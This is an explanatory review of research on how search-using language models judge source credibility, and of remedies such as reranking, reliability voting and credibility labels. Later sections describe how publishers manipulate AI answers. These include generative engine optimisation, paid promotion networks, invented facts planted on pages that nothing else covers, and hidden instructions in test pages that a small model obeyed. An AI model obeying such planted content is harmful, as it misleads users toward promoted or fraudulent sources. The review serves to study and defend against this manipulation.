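If the probability of answer A rises from 50 to 65 percent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

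Every model preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Within each type, all the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made only a small difference. Most models rarely chose the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, even when two anonymous tables gave them no basis for a choice.

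When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models mostly ranked sources in the same order as when they chose between tables, but with much larger differences between sources. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to find out which ones will influence its answers.

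Ranking sources by type is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but it can fail badly. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper Pravda about atomic submarines. Governments also have their own interests. The preference for large audiences is of little use with attention-funded sources, because attracting large audiences is their business. In the beetroot case, a model with these preferences would trust the video host least if it recognised the host as an individual. It might not distinguish the tabloid from the news agency, since both look like the press.

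### Saying it twice

The ranking turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the most and least preferred types, and gave the social media answer more support in three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
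| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all the models switched from the agency's answer to the social media users' answer. In the third, they still preferred the agency.

The models responded mainly to the amount of repeated text and only slightly to the number of sources, which is nearly the reverse of what a good reasoner would do. Showing the same user's table twice should have no effect, because a copy adds no evidence, though a second user might add some.

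Models did the same when the repeated table had no source at all. People have a related weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which they tend to consider a statement more accurate after hearing it again. For a search-using model, the practical danger arises when several search results carry the same paragraph.

The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let mere repetition influence their choice. This moved the answers in the right direction, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking.

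Their more successful remedy was to train the model to give the same answer with and without repetition. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and adjusted it while leaving the original unchanged. The original acted as a teacher and always saw the two tables without repetition. The copy, or student, saw some cases without repetition and some in which one table appeared twice. In both, its task was to match the teacher's probabilities. The training minimised

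$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D(t_U\,\|\,s_U)+(1-\lambda)\,D(t_U\,\|\,s_R)$$

Here $t_U$ is the teacher's answer without repetition, and $s_U$ and $s_R$ are the student's answers without and with repetition. $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.2, so training penalised the student four times as heavily for being swayed by repetition as for departing from its original preferences.

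The student was trained on newspapers and named people, then tested on government agencies and social media users with a prompt that asked it to consider credibility. When a table without a source appeared twice against a government agency's table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the student kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect fell by 78.3 percent.

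That is a large improvement, and it carried over to types of source that the student hadn't seen in training. But the researchers tested the method on just one small model with tidy tables. They acknowledge that software could have deleted the duplicate tables here. Rewritten copies on the web are harder to remove. A model trained to disregard repetition might also disregard real confirmation, which the study doesn't test. The method also preserves whatever ranking the model started with, including any bad preferences.

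### Strong preferences, weak discernment

The two sets of results seem to conflict. The models in one study ranked sources consistently, while those in the other hardly reacted to the source at all. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of sources tested. The name alone shows that a civil registry is a public body and that @GrantedMortal7505 isn't. But all 132 sources in Learn2Discern were news sites, and the name of a news site often doesn't show whether it is reliable. To judge that, a model needs to have learned something about the site's record.

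That explanation isn't sufficient, because models can also strongly prefer some real newspapers to others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet labels, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently favoured certain outlets and largely agreed on which.

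The researchers found the same with real articles. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents news from different political sides, and asked each model to choose one report per event. Revealing or swapping the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. A right-leaning story was more likely to be chosen when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist reports.

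The task seems to explain why names mattered so much more here. Khan and colleagues made the models choose between sources, and a choice can exaggerate a small preference. Someone who trusts one newspaper slightly more than another might pick it every time when the stories are otherwise the same, yet believe its reports only slightly more. Learn2Discern instead measures how much a model believes reports from a single source. Schuster and colleagues also made the model choose, using invented facts that it couldn't check against its own knowledge.

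A preference can also be strong without being accurate. Khan and colleagues measured whether models favoured the same outlets consistently, but didn't compare those preferences with the outlets' track records. A model that always favoured the more famous newspaper would have strong preferences but might have almost no source discernment. The evidence fits this fairly well, since popularity mattered more than reliability in Learn2Discern and circulation mattered for the invented newspapers.

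Some of the preferences in the study by Khan and colleagues were sensible. In a test with research papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for medical topics and 19 percent for computer vision. Other preferences weren't sensible, because they changed with how the same source was labeled. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its handle on X. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the label gave its age in years or its founding date. If a preference depends this much on the form of a name, an impostor could benefit from copying a trusted outlet's name.

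A search system could have the model compare two publishers side by side, since the model will probably react more to who they are than it would when reading one page and revising its answer. The comparison will improve the answer only if the model's preferences are accurate, and with correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 with expert ratings, they are at best a rough guide. A reliability score from outside the model would be safer where one exists.

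### Newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The newest model in Learn2Discern is GPT-5. Yang and Menczer tested GPT-4o and other models from the same period, and Schuster and colleagues tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, none newer than Gemma 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did near-perfect arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether they can judge for themselves how reliable a newspaper is.

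*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on web searches for products, hotels and research papers. Several of the models were from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results, so neither factor could explain the models' choices. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer.

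These preferences could outweigh the quality of the item. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time in the typical case. That fell to 19 percent when both sites were neutral and 2 percent when the better item came from the preferred site and the worse one from the avoided site.

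The site's name was partly responsible. When Song and colleagues swapped the names and addresses of two products, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often under a preferred name than under one it avoided. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 38.5 points. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. So sensitivity to the source shows no sign of disappearing as models improve, at least in shopping. The study didn't include news or check whether the preferred sites deserved their advantage. A buyer might prefer a familiar shop for good reasons that the list of requirements didn't cover, such as how it handles returns.

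The study also shows one way such preferences can arise. The researchers trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request, using invented shops with names such as Kelto and Varnis. When Kelto's product was better in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose Kelto 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. When it was better in only 20 percent, they chose it about a quarter of the time. With an even split, they had no preference. The same kind of balanced training almost eliminated an existing preference for Amazon.

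It is reasonable for a model to learn that some sources tend to be better, just as readers learn a newspaper's record. It becomes a problem when the model uses the name instead of information available to it. Models in the study sometimes justified a choice by saying that a shop was usually cheap when the page didn't give a price. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. If models treat news the same way, the publisher's name would matter less on a page that states how many volunteers a trial had and who paid for it.

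## Which methods make a model weigh its sources, and how well do they work?

Telling a model to weigh its sources by reliability has little effect, so researchers have tried other methods. Some change which pages the model sees, or compare what several publishers say before the model answers. Others give the model information about the publisher, train it to follow credibility labels, or check the answer afterwards.

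### Reordering the search results

The simplest method multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a number for the kind of source it comes from. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the formula

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s)$$

where $\lambda(s)$ is the reliability prior, which expresses how far to trust source type $s$ before reading the page. They chose the values themselves: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. Their system fetches 15 pages by similarity alone, recalculates the scores and keeps the best five.

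With invented similarities, the formula would rank the beetroot pages and the researchers' paper like this:

| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabloid | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Video host | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2 | 5 |
| Capsule company's blog | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 3 | 4 |
| News agency | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4 | 3 |
| Researchers' paper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 5 | 2 |

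The paper rises from last place to second, and the video drops to last. But the tabloid stays first because it counts as established news, as the agency does, and its headline closely matches the question. A separate prior for tabloids would fix this, but someone would have to decide which newspapers are tabloids.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on ten medical questions and a collection of 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of the top five documents that were relevant rose from 48 to 72 percent. The average number of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and for two questions the number rose from one to two. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

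The larger improvement is in relevance, which the researchers judged by topic, so it doesn't show that the answers would be more accurate. It isn't obvious why a prior about sources would improve relevance, but in this collection the pages on the right topics may have come mostly from the favoured types of source.

Many misleading pages probably survived partly because a low prior can remove a page only if a better page is available to replace it. For example, a misleading post with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.32, while a government page on a loosely related subject, with a similarity of 0.3, scores only 0.27.

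The test was also easier than the real web, because every misleading document was accurately labelled as a user's post or AI-generated text. When the researchers gave these documents the labels of more reputable sources, the method was worse at keeping them out. A web page's metadata rarely includes a trustworthy label of this kind, and software that recognises newspapers by their layout might well give the Kalamazoo Beacon a prior of 0.75.

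A system could adjust its priors with experience. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did this using the known right answers, and suggest that a real system might use signals such as how long people spend on a page. Time spent would be a poor signal for attention-funded sources, because the system would learn to trust the pages that hold people's attention. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that keeps a score for each source and updates it from users' feedback on the answers. This can distinguish between two newspapers, which a single prior for all news can't do. But the scores depend on users being able to judge the answers, and the man with high blood pressure can't tell whether the answer he got about beetroot was right.

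### Learning reliability from agreement

Hwang and colleagues estimate reliability without anyone labelling sources or checking facts. Their method, Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), works in five steps before the system goes into use:

1. Write questions that the sources' documents should answer, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
2. Search each source separately, and have a language model answer every question from that source's documents alone. Record "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant or its documents don't support the model's answer. Group answers that mean the same thing.
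3. Give every source one vote, and treat the most popular answer to each question as correct.
4. Estimate each source's reliability $\hat{w}_i$ as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring every "I don't know".
5. Give source $i$ a new voting weight $v_i$, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new weights until they stop changing.

The weight is

$$v_i=N\hat{w}_i-1$$

where $N$ is the number of sources, and so the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that matched the winner only one time in $N$, as it would by picking among $N$ answers at random, gets a weight of zero.

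One test question was about when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* began. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three had no answer. A simple vote would pick 2018. But the method had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were only 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the method chose 2017, the correct answer.

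Querying every source for every question would be slow, so RA-RAG queries sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, and stops once four have returned an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with nine invented sources, some right 90 percent of the time and the others only 10 percent. These are the shares of real Google search questions that a small Llama model answered correctly:

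| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | One vote per source | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a version that was given each source's true reliability. Surprisingly, a method based on agreement could find two good sources among seven bad ones. This worked because whenever a source was wrong, the researchers picked its answer at random from nine wrong ones, so the bad sources rarely agreed with each other. The good sources agreed often, because each question had only one right answer.

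Bad sources that copy from each other would reverse this advantage. Suppose four careful outlets are always right, and five websites reprint the same feed, which is right on 10 percent of questions. When the feed is wrong, its answer wins by five votes to four. The algorithm then gives the five websites a reliability of 100 percent and the careful outlets 10 percent, the reverse of their true accuracy. Further rounds repeat the mistake, because each copy now has a weight of 8 and each careful outlet −0.1.

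RA-RAG adapts a 2014 algorithm by Hongwei Li and Bin Yu for combining the answers of online workers who label data. Computer scientists had earlier applied the same circular reasoning to websites, under the name truth discovery. A site is reliable if its facts are right, and a fact is probably right if reliable sites state it. Some truth-discovery algorithms also looked for copying, which RA-RAG doesn't do. Two accurate sites will share many true facts, but two sites that make the same unusual mistakes have probably copied.

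In 2015, researchers at Google proposed a related score called Knowledge-Based Trust, which rated websites by the accuracy of the facts that software extracted from them. Popular gossip sites tended to rank high by the number of links pointing to them but low on this score. This suggests that the score can help distinguish accuracy from attention, although software can extract facts only from pages that state them plainly.

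Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on three real sources: two politicians whose claims the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and an X account that shares breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and searched Google News for answers. The method estimated that 17.5 percent of the first politician's claims were true, when the real figure was 16.5 percent. It estimated 54 percent for the second politician and 66 percent for the X account, when the real figures were 61 and 74 percent.

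Those results are good, but fact-checkers had already examined the politicians' claims, so the search may often have found their verdicts. The researchers note that specialised subjects would be harder because there are fewer pages to compare. They also warn that a reliable account can start spreading falsehoods after someone hacks it, and the weights would be out of date until the next update.

### Rewarding honest sources with visibility

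RA-RAG treats a source's reliability as fixed. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) instead assumes that authors respond to how the system treats them. In its model, an author chooses whether to spend money on checking facts and whether to report the results honestly, and gains if the AI system includes their page in its summary.

Their method breaks a draft summary into separate claims and records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. It judges a page only on claims drawn from other pages, so an author can't choose an easy test. It then compares each page with the others. The expected result of comparing two pages that take a side on every claim is

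$$P(\text{agree on the same claim})-P(\text{agree on two unrelated claims})$$

Suppose half of the claims are true and the other page is always right. A page that is also always right agrees with it on every claim but agrees on only half of unrelated pairs, so it scores 0.5. A page that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.3. A page that supports every claim agrees with the other page half the time, both on the same claim and on unrelated pairs, so it scores zero. The system drops pages that score below a threshold and rewrites the summary from the rest.

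Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, an author can't do better than to check the facts and report them honestly. The proof makes some strong assumptions: that sources make their errors independently, that the other pages are informative on average, and that a place in the summary is worth more to the author than the effort of checking.

The test of the method used invented pages, most of which contained the right answer. For each question, two pages were wrong, and one of these also contained hidden instructions to the model. On real Google questions, 72 percent of the method's summaries gave the right answer, compared with 25 percent of ordinary summaries and 39 percent of summaries built from claims that most pages supported. The ordinary summaries probably did badly partly because a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed the hidden instructions. Much of the gain may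 therefore come from protection against manipulation, which a stronger model might need less.

The method also worked when four colluding pages contradicted every claim. It scored them close to zero because they rejected true and false claims alike. But pages that copied the same false story would agree claim by claim, and the formula can't distinguish this from independent confirmation.

Any method based on agreement can also penalise a source for being the only one to get a story right. If six outlets had repeated the American military's account of Samarra, a reporter who checked the hospital and contradicted them would have scored low. Cost is another obstacle to wide use. Jiang and colleagues' method used about 174,000 input tokens and cost around seven cents per question, although they suggest running it on a sample of questions to build up reputations for sources.

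### Describing the publisher to the model

An Iranian news agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, but the BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake. Someone who knows the two outlets can easily decide which to believe. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could too, given the same background knowledge about them, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*.

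They collected 611 claims for which GPT-4 found Google results on both sides. Ratings of the publishers came from Media Bias/Fact Check. The researchers used this information at three different stages. They removed pages from poorly rated publishers, added a credibility score to the ranking formula, or placed a short description of the publisher beside each passage. These are the shares of claims that three models judged correctly:

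| Use of the publisher's rating | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove pages from poorly rated publishers | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe the publisher beside each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Descriptions helped slightly, but reranking made all three models worse. A credible outlet's page may say little about the claim in question, so ranking it higher can push out a more useful page. The researchers also point out that a description contains information that a single score leaves out.

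The improvements are smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1 on a measure that weights true and false claims equally, but the results show a gain of about 3 points at most when the prompt stays the same. The accuracy figures also call for caution because about 80 percent of the claims were false, so a program that called every claim false would score 79.5 percent, higher than almost every figure in the table.

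Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't rate every publisher, so the researchers also had a model write descriptions from web searches, but these didn't clearly improve the results. People may not gain much from such descriptions either. In a small test, four language researchers judged conflicting evidence with about 49 percent accuracy without descriptions, 50 percent with expert descriptions and 48 percent when some descriptions came from AI.

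### Training a model to follow labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tried to teach models to use credibility labels. They labeled every document in about 15,000 training examples as high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5, given the right answers, then wrote explanations that took the labels into account, and the researchers trained smaller models to produce similar explanations.

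One study tested language models on news quiz questions, with fake articles making up 75 percent of the documents. The fake articles were labeled as low credibility and the real ones as high. Mistral 7B answered 20 percent of the questions correctly without labels, 32 percent with labels in the prompt, and 61 percent after it was trained to use them. Without training, adding labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23 to 41 percent but lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score from 43 to 28 percent.

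Part of the gain comes from training on similar examples, even without labels or explanations. That training alone raised Llama 2 7B from 18 to 33 percent, and the full method raised it to 44 percent. But the models also learned to use labels beyond the kind they were trained on. The training labels described how well a document matched the question, and the models could also apply labels based on the source's reliability.

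Pan and colleagues argue for labeling poorly rated documents rather than removing them, because some of the ratings will be wrong. Their evidence is weak, since they compared their trained model with untrained models that were not given the documents. But Ge and colleagues also found almost no benefit from removing pages.

*CrAM* (2024) reduces the influence of less credible documents without retraining the model. As a language model writes each word, parts of it called attention heads determine how much influence each earlier word has. The method identifies the heads that most affect the answer and reduces the attention they give to documents with low credibility scores. It improved accuracy by more than 20 percent over ordinary RAG on two datasets and also did better than a model trained for the task. Because it needs access to the model's internal workings, only the company that runs a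 closed model could use it on that model.

Both methods help a model act on a judgement that somebody else has to supply. In the news quiz, the best model got almost four in ten questions wrong even with perfect labels. A search system would have much worse labels. A tabloid's true stories would also get the same low label as its false ones, unless the system judged each claim as well.

### Measuring disagreement and checking the answer

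Other methods check whether the evidence justifies an answer at all. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small model to score how strongly each of five passages supports each possible answer. It then turns these scores into degrees of belief and leaves some belief uncommitted when the evidence is thin.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and a passage gets 8 points of evidence for one of them. Belief in that answer is 8 divided by the points plus the number of answers, which is 0.8, and the other 0.2 is uncommitted. If a second passage supports the opposite answer just as strongly, the conflict $K$ between them is 0.8 times 0.8, or 0.64. The combined uncertainty is

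$$U=h+\lambda K$$

where $h$ is the product of the two uncommitted parts and $\lambda$, here 0.6, is the share of the conflict that counts as uncertainty. In this case $U$ is 0.04 plus 0.38, or 0.42. The model answers directly when $U$ is below 0.35, describes the disagreement when it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer when it is higher.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on questions with unreliable or contradictory search results. About 35 percent of their system's answers contained unsupported or contradicted statements, compared with 68 percent for ordinary RAG and 45 percent for the best rival method. Their system explained disagreements between sources in 51 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for ordinary RAG and 35 percent for the best rival. It also declined to answer more often, in 39 percent of cases. On ordinary questions, it was about as accurate as the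 best rival.

The system treats every passage as equally reliable, which the researchers list as a limitation. A single page from an unreliable site can therefore prevent a definite answer even when the other evidence is good. One possible remedy is to multiply each passage's belief by its source's reliability. If the second passage in the example came from a source with a reliability of 0.3, its belief would fall to 0.24 and the combined uncertainty to 0.27, so the model would answer directly.

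Copying causes the opposite problem. If all four beetroot pages supported the claim with a belief of 0.8, the combined uncertainty would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, and the system would be almost certain of the claim even though the pages all rely on a single trial.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measure a different conflict, between what a model learned in training and the text it retrieves. They train the model to decline when neither supports an answer. In those cases, they score even a correct answer below "I don't know", because it would be a lucky guess. This may make a model more honest about its limits, but doesn't help it choose between the news agency and the tabloid.

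A system can also check the finished text. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that compares each claim in a news summary with the original article, Wikipedia and web search results. Two language models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, and the system rewrites the claim if their average rating is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't give any of the three kinds of evidence a fixed weight.

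The system left correct summaries intact but missed most of the errors. On 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a planted mistake, the average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. Human raters gave the corrected versions of 50 summaries 4.08 out of 5 for factual reliability and the originals 3.72, a surprisingly large difference given that the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries.

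### Copying, topics, unknown sources and motives

The methods vary in how they would handle four common problems with web pages:

| Method | Sources copy each other | Reliability varies by topic | Source is unknown | Motive favours one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability prior | Counts every copy | Needs separate priors | Ranks it below blogs | Ignores it |
| RA-RAG | Trusts copies more | Uses one weight per source | Can estimate a weight | Ignores it |
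| Jiang and colleagues | Rewards copies | Scores each question separately | Needs no record | Lowers trust in every answer |
| Publisher descriptions | Doesn't detect it | Could mention it | Needs a new description | Could mention it |
| Credibility labels and attention | Doesn't detect it | Needs labels by topic | Needs a label | Ignores it |
| EVIDENTIALRAG | Becomes more certain | Ignores it | Treats it like any other | Ignores it |
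| Xie and Ni | Doesn't detect it | Ignores it | Treats it like any other | Ignores it |

None of these methods accounts for websites copying claims, and copying most affects the methods that rely on agreement. A system that uses them would first have to trace claims to their origins, so it could count votes by origin instead of by website.

Variation in a source's reliability by topic is easier to fix. Hwang and colleagues leave the definition of a source open, so a system could treat a newspaper's health pages and its political pages as two sources, though each would need enough test questions of its own. Methods that judge a page by comparing it with others are suited to unknown sources, but they have little to compare when a new site publishes an exclusive story.

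Only Jiang and colleagues model incentives explicitly. They include the incentive to appear in the AI summary but leave out the money a page earns from human visitors. A tabloid that makes most of its income from people who open its stories might choose a headline that draws more readers, even if that kept it out of the summary.

Their score also doesn't show which way a source is biased. If an accurate outlet began reporting half of its bad news as good news, its expected score would halve, but the method would still trust its good and bad news equally, even though the bad news would be much stronger evidence. Of the methods in the table, only a written description of the publisher can include this kind of information, such as "This company sells the capsules it recommends". Ge and colleagues gave models descriptions that covered bias, but didn't test whether the models believed a biased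 publisher more when it reported something against its own interest.

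## What happens when publishers write for the machine?

Publishers have to get the man with high blood pressure to open their pages if he does his own reading, but he may not open any if a search-using model reads them for him. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 percent of people who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources. Without a summary, 15 percent clicked on an ordinary result. Publishers probably lose fewer visits than these figures suggest, because people can still click on the ordinary results below a summary. But publishers now have a strong reason to try to influence the answer itself, by getting the model to retrieve their page, cite it or recommend what they sell.

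This change hurts attention-funded publishers most. The tabloid earns nothing from its beetroot story if nobody opens it, but the capsule company doesn't need the visit if the answer recommends capsules to the man. AI answers therefore give an advantage to publishers who profit from what people believe or buy.

Some ad-funded sites are growing anyway. In *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) report that monthly advertising requests for pages of "AI slop", or cheap mass-produced AI text, rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. They link the growth to attempts to attract AI systems, though AI has also made such sites cheaper to run.

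### Adding quotations and statistics

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing pages so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend them. The term comes from Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, who had GPT-3.5 answer queries from the top five Google results. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways and measured how its share of the answer changed:

$$V_i=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_i}|s|\,e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{s}|s|}$$

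Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, $S_i$ is the set of sentences that cite page $i$, $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is the sentence's position and $n$ is the number of sentences. In an answer with four equally long sentences, a page scores 0.19 if only the first sentence cites it and 0.09 if only the last one does.

With the five pages' shares scaled to add up to 100, an unchanged page averaged 19.3. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, and adding references to 24.6. Repeating words from the query, an old trick for search engines, lowered it to 17.7. The gain from quotations is 41 percent, which is where the often-quoted "up to 40 percent" comes from.

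Quotations, statistics and references are also what a reader might look for in a careful article. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) points out that the experiment did not strictly require the additions to be true. So the capsule company might gain as much from inventing a cardiologist's quotation as from finding a real one.

Martinez also explains why the 40 percent says little about the open web. The rewritten page was already one of the five that the model read, but a real page has to get that far first:

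$$P(\text{cited})=P(\text{search})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{search})\times P(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the model always searches, and a rewrite lowers a page's chance of retrieval from 10 to 7 percent but raises its chance of citation after retrieval from 20 to 28 percent. The page's overall chance of citation stays at about 2 percent. In a test that included retrieval, rewriting only the body of a page reduced citations by about 6 percent. In another test, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject produced a significant gain. Gains also shrink as competitors adopt the same techniques, because an answer can cite only so many sources.

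### Paying for many pages

Publishers can also try to get more pages into the search results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 396,188 citations over three months. It found that 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, while 83 percent of Gemini's went to other sites, including 13 percent to Reddit. A company that wants to appear in Gemini's answers therefore has a reason to get praise for itself published on other sites.

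Agencies sell this as a service. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from one agency and noted which accounts published them. They used those accounts to find others that promoted clients in a coordinated way. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classed 466,357 of the accounts' articles as paid promotion.

These accounts have very few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles. Many have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they repost real news between promotions. Their most common format is now the ranked list, which answers a question such as which liver tablets are best and ranks the client first. Ranked lists and similar buying recommendations grew from 16 percent of the promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025.

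The researchers then put buyers' questions to nine AI assistants. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, 4.5 percent came from the network's accounts. The share rises to 20 percent if it includes copies on other sites and every page that names the client, some of which are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share by both measures (18 and 38 percent). For ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't trace any cited page to the network's accounts or articles, although 16 percent of the pages it cited named the client. The network had targeted all these questions, so its share of citations is presumably lower for others.

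In a larger set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52 percent of the time and the leading brands 68 percent. Clients with more articles didn't appear in more answers, and some clients are well known enough to appear without help, so these figures don't prove that the articles worked.

In one case, though, the connection between the published articles and the AI's answers is close. Over two years, a network of 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of which ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers and cited pages that contained it, so those answers would have passed a test of whether their sources supported them. When the researchers asked which GEO agencies were good, 21 of 25 answers recommended at least one that the network had promoted.

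### Questions with few other sources

A single article can influence AI answers without a wider campaign. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists on his own website. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

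A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title by inventing a later contest, but failed. Germain thinks he kept it because more pages mentioned his victory, including the BBC article in which he explained that it was false.

Hot-dog eating among journalists was an easy subject to dominate because nobody else had written about it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic attempt. Four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The invented concept may have succeeded because no other pages covered it.

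The same weakness can cost shoppers money. In November 2026, the company Podqi tested three chatbots with questions about where to buy some 151 brands. The test covered 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real shops, revived the names of closed ones or sold imitations.

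Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent mentioned it without comment and only 9 percent warned the shopper. Smaller brands were affected most, perhaps because fewer genuine pages mention them. The risk was also higher for some questions, such as where to find a brand's regional website.

A fake shop can copy everything a visitor sees on the real one. TechSpot describes clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. The clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Their design and product descriptions would have given a model no sign that they were fake.

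### Pages written by AI

Good writing used to be a weak sign that somebody had put effort into a page, but with AI it now takes almost no effort to produce. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search products 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classed about 16 percent of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

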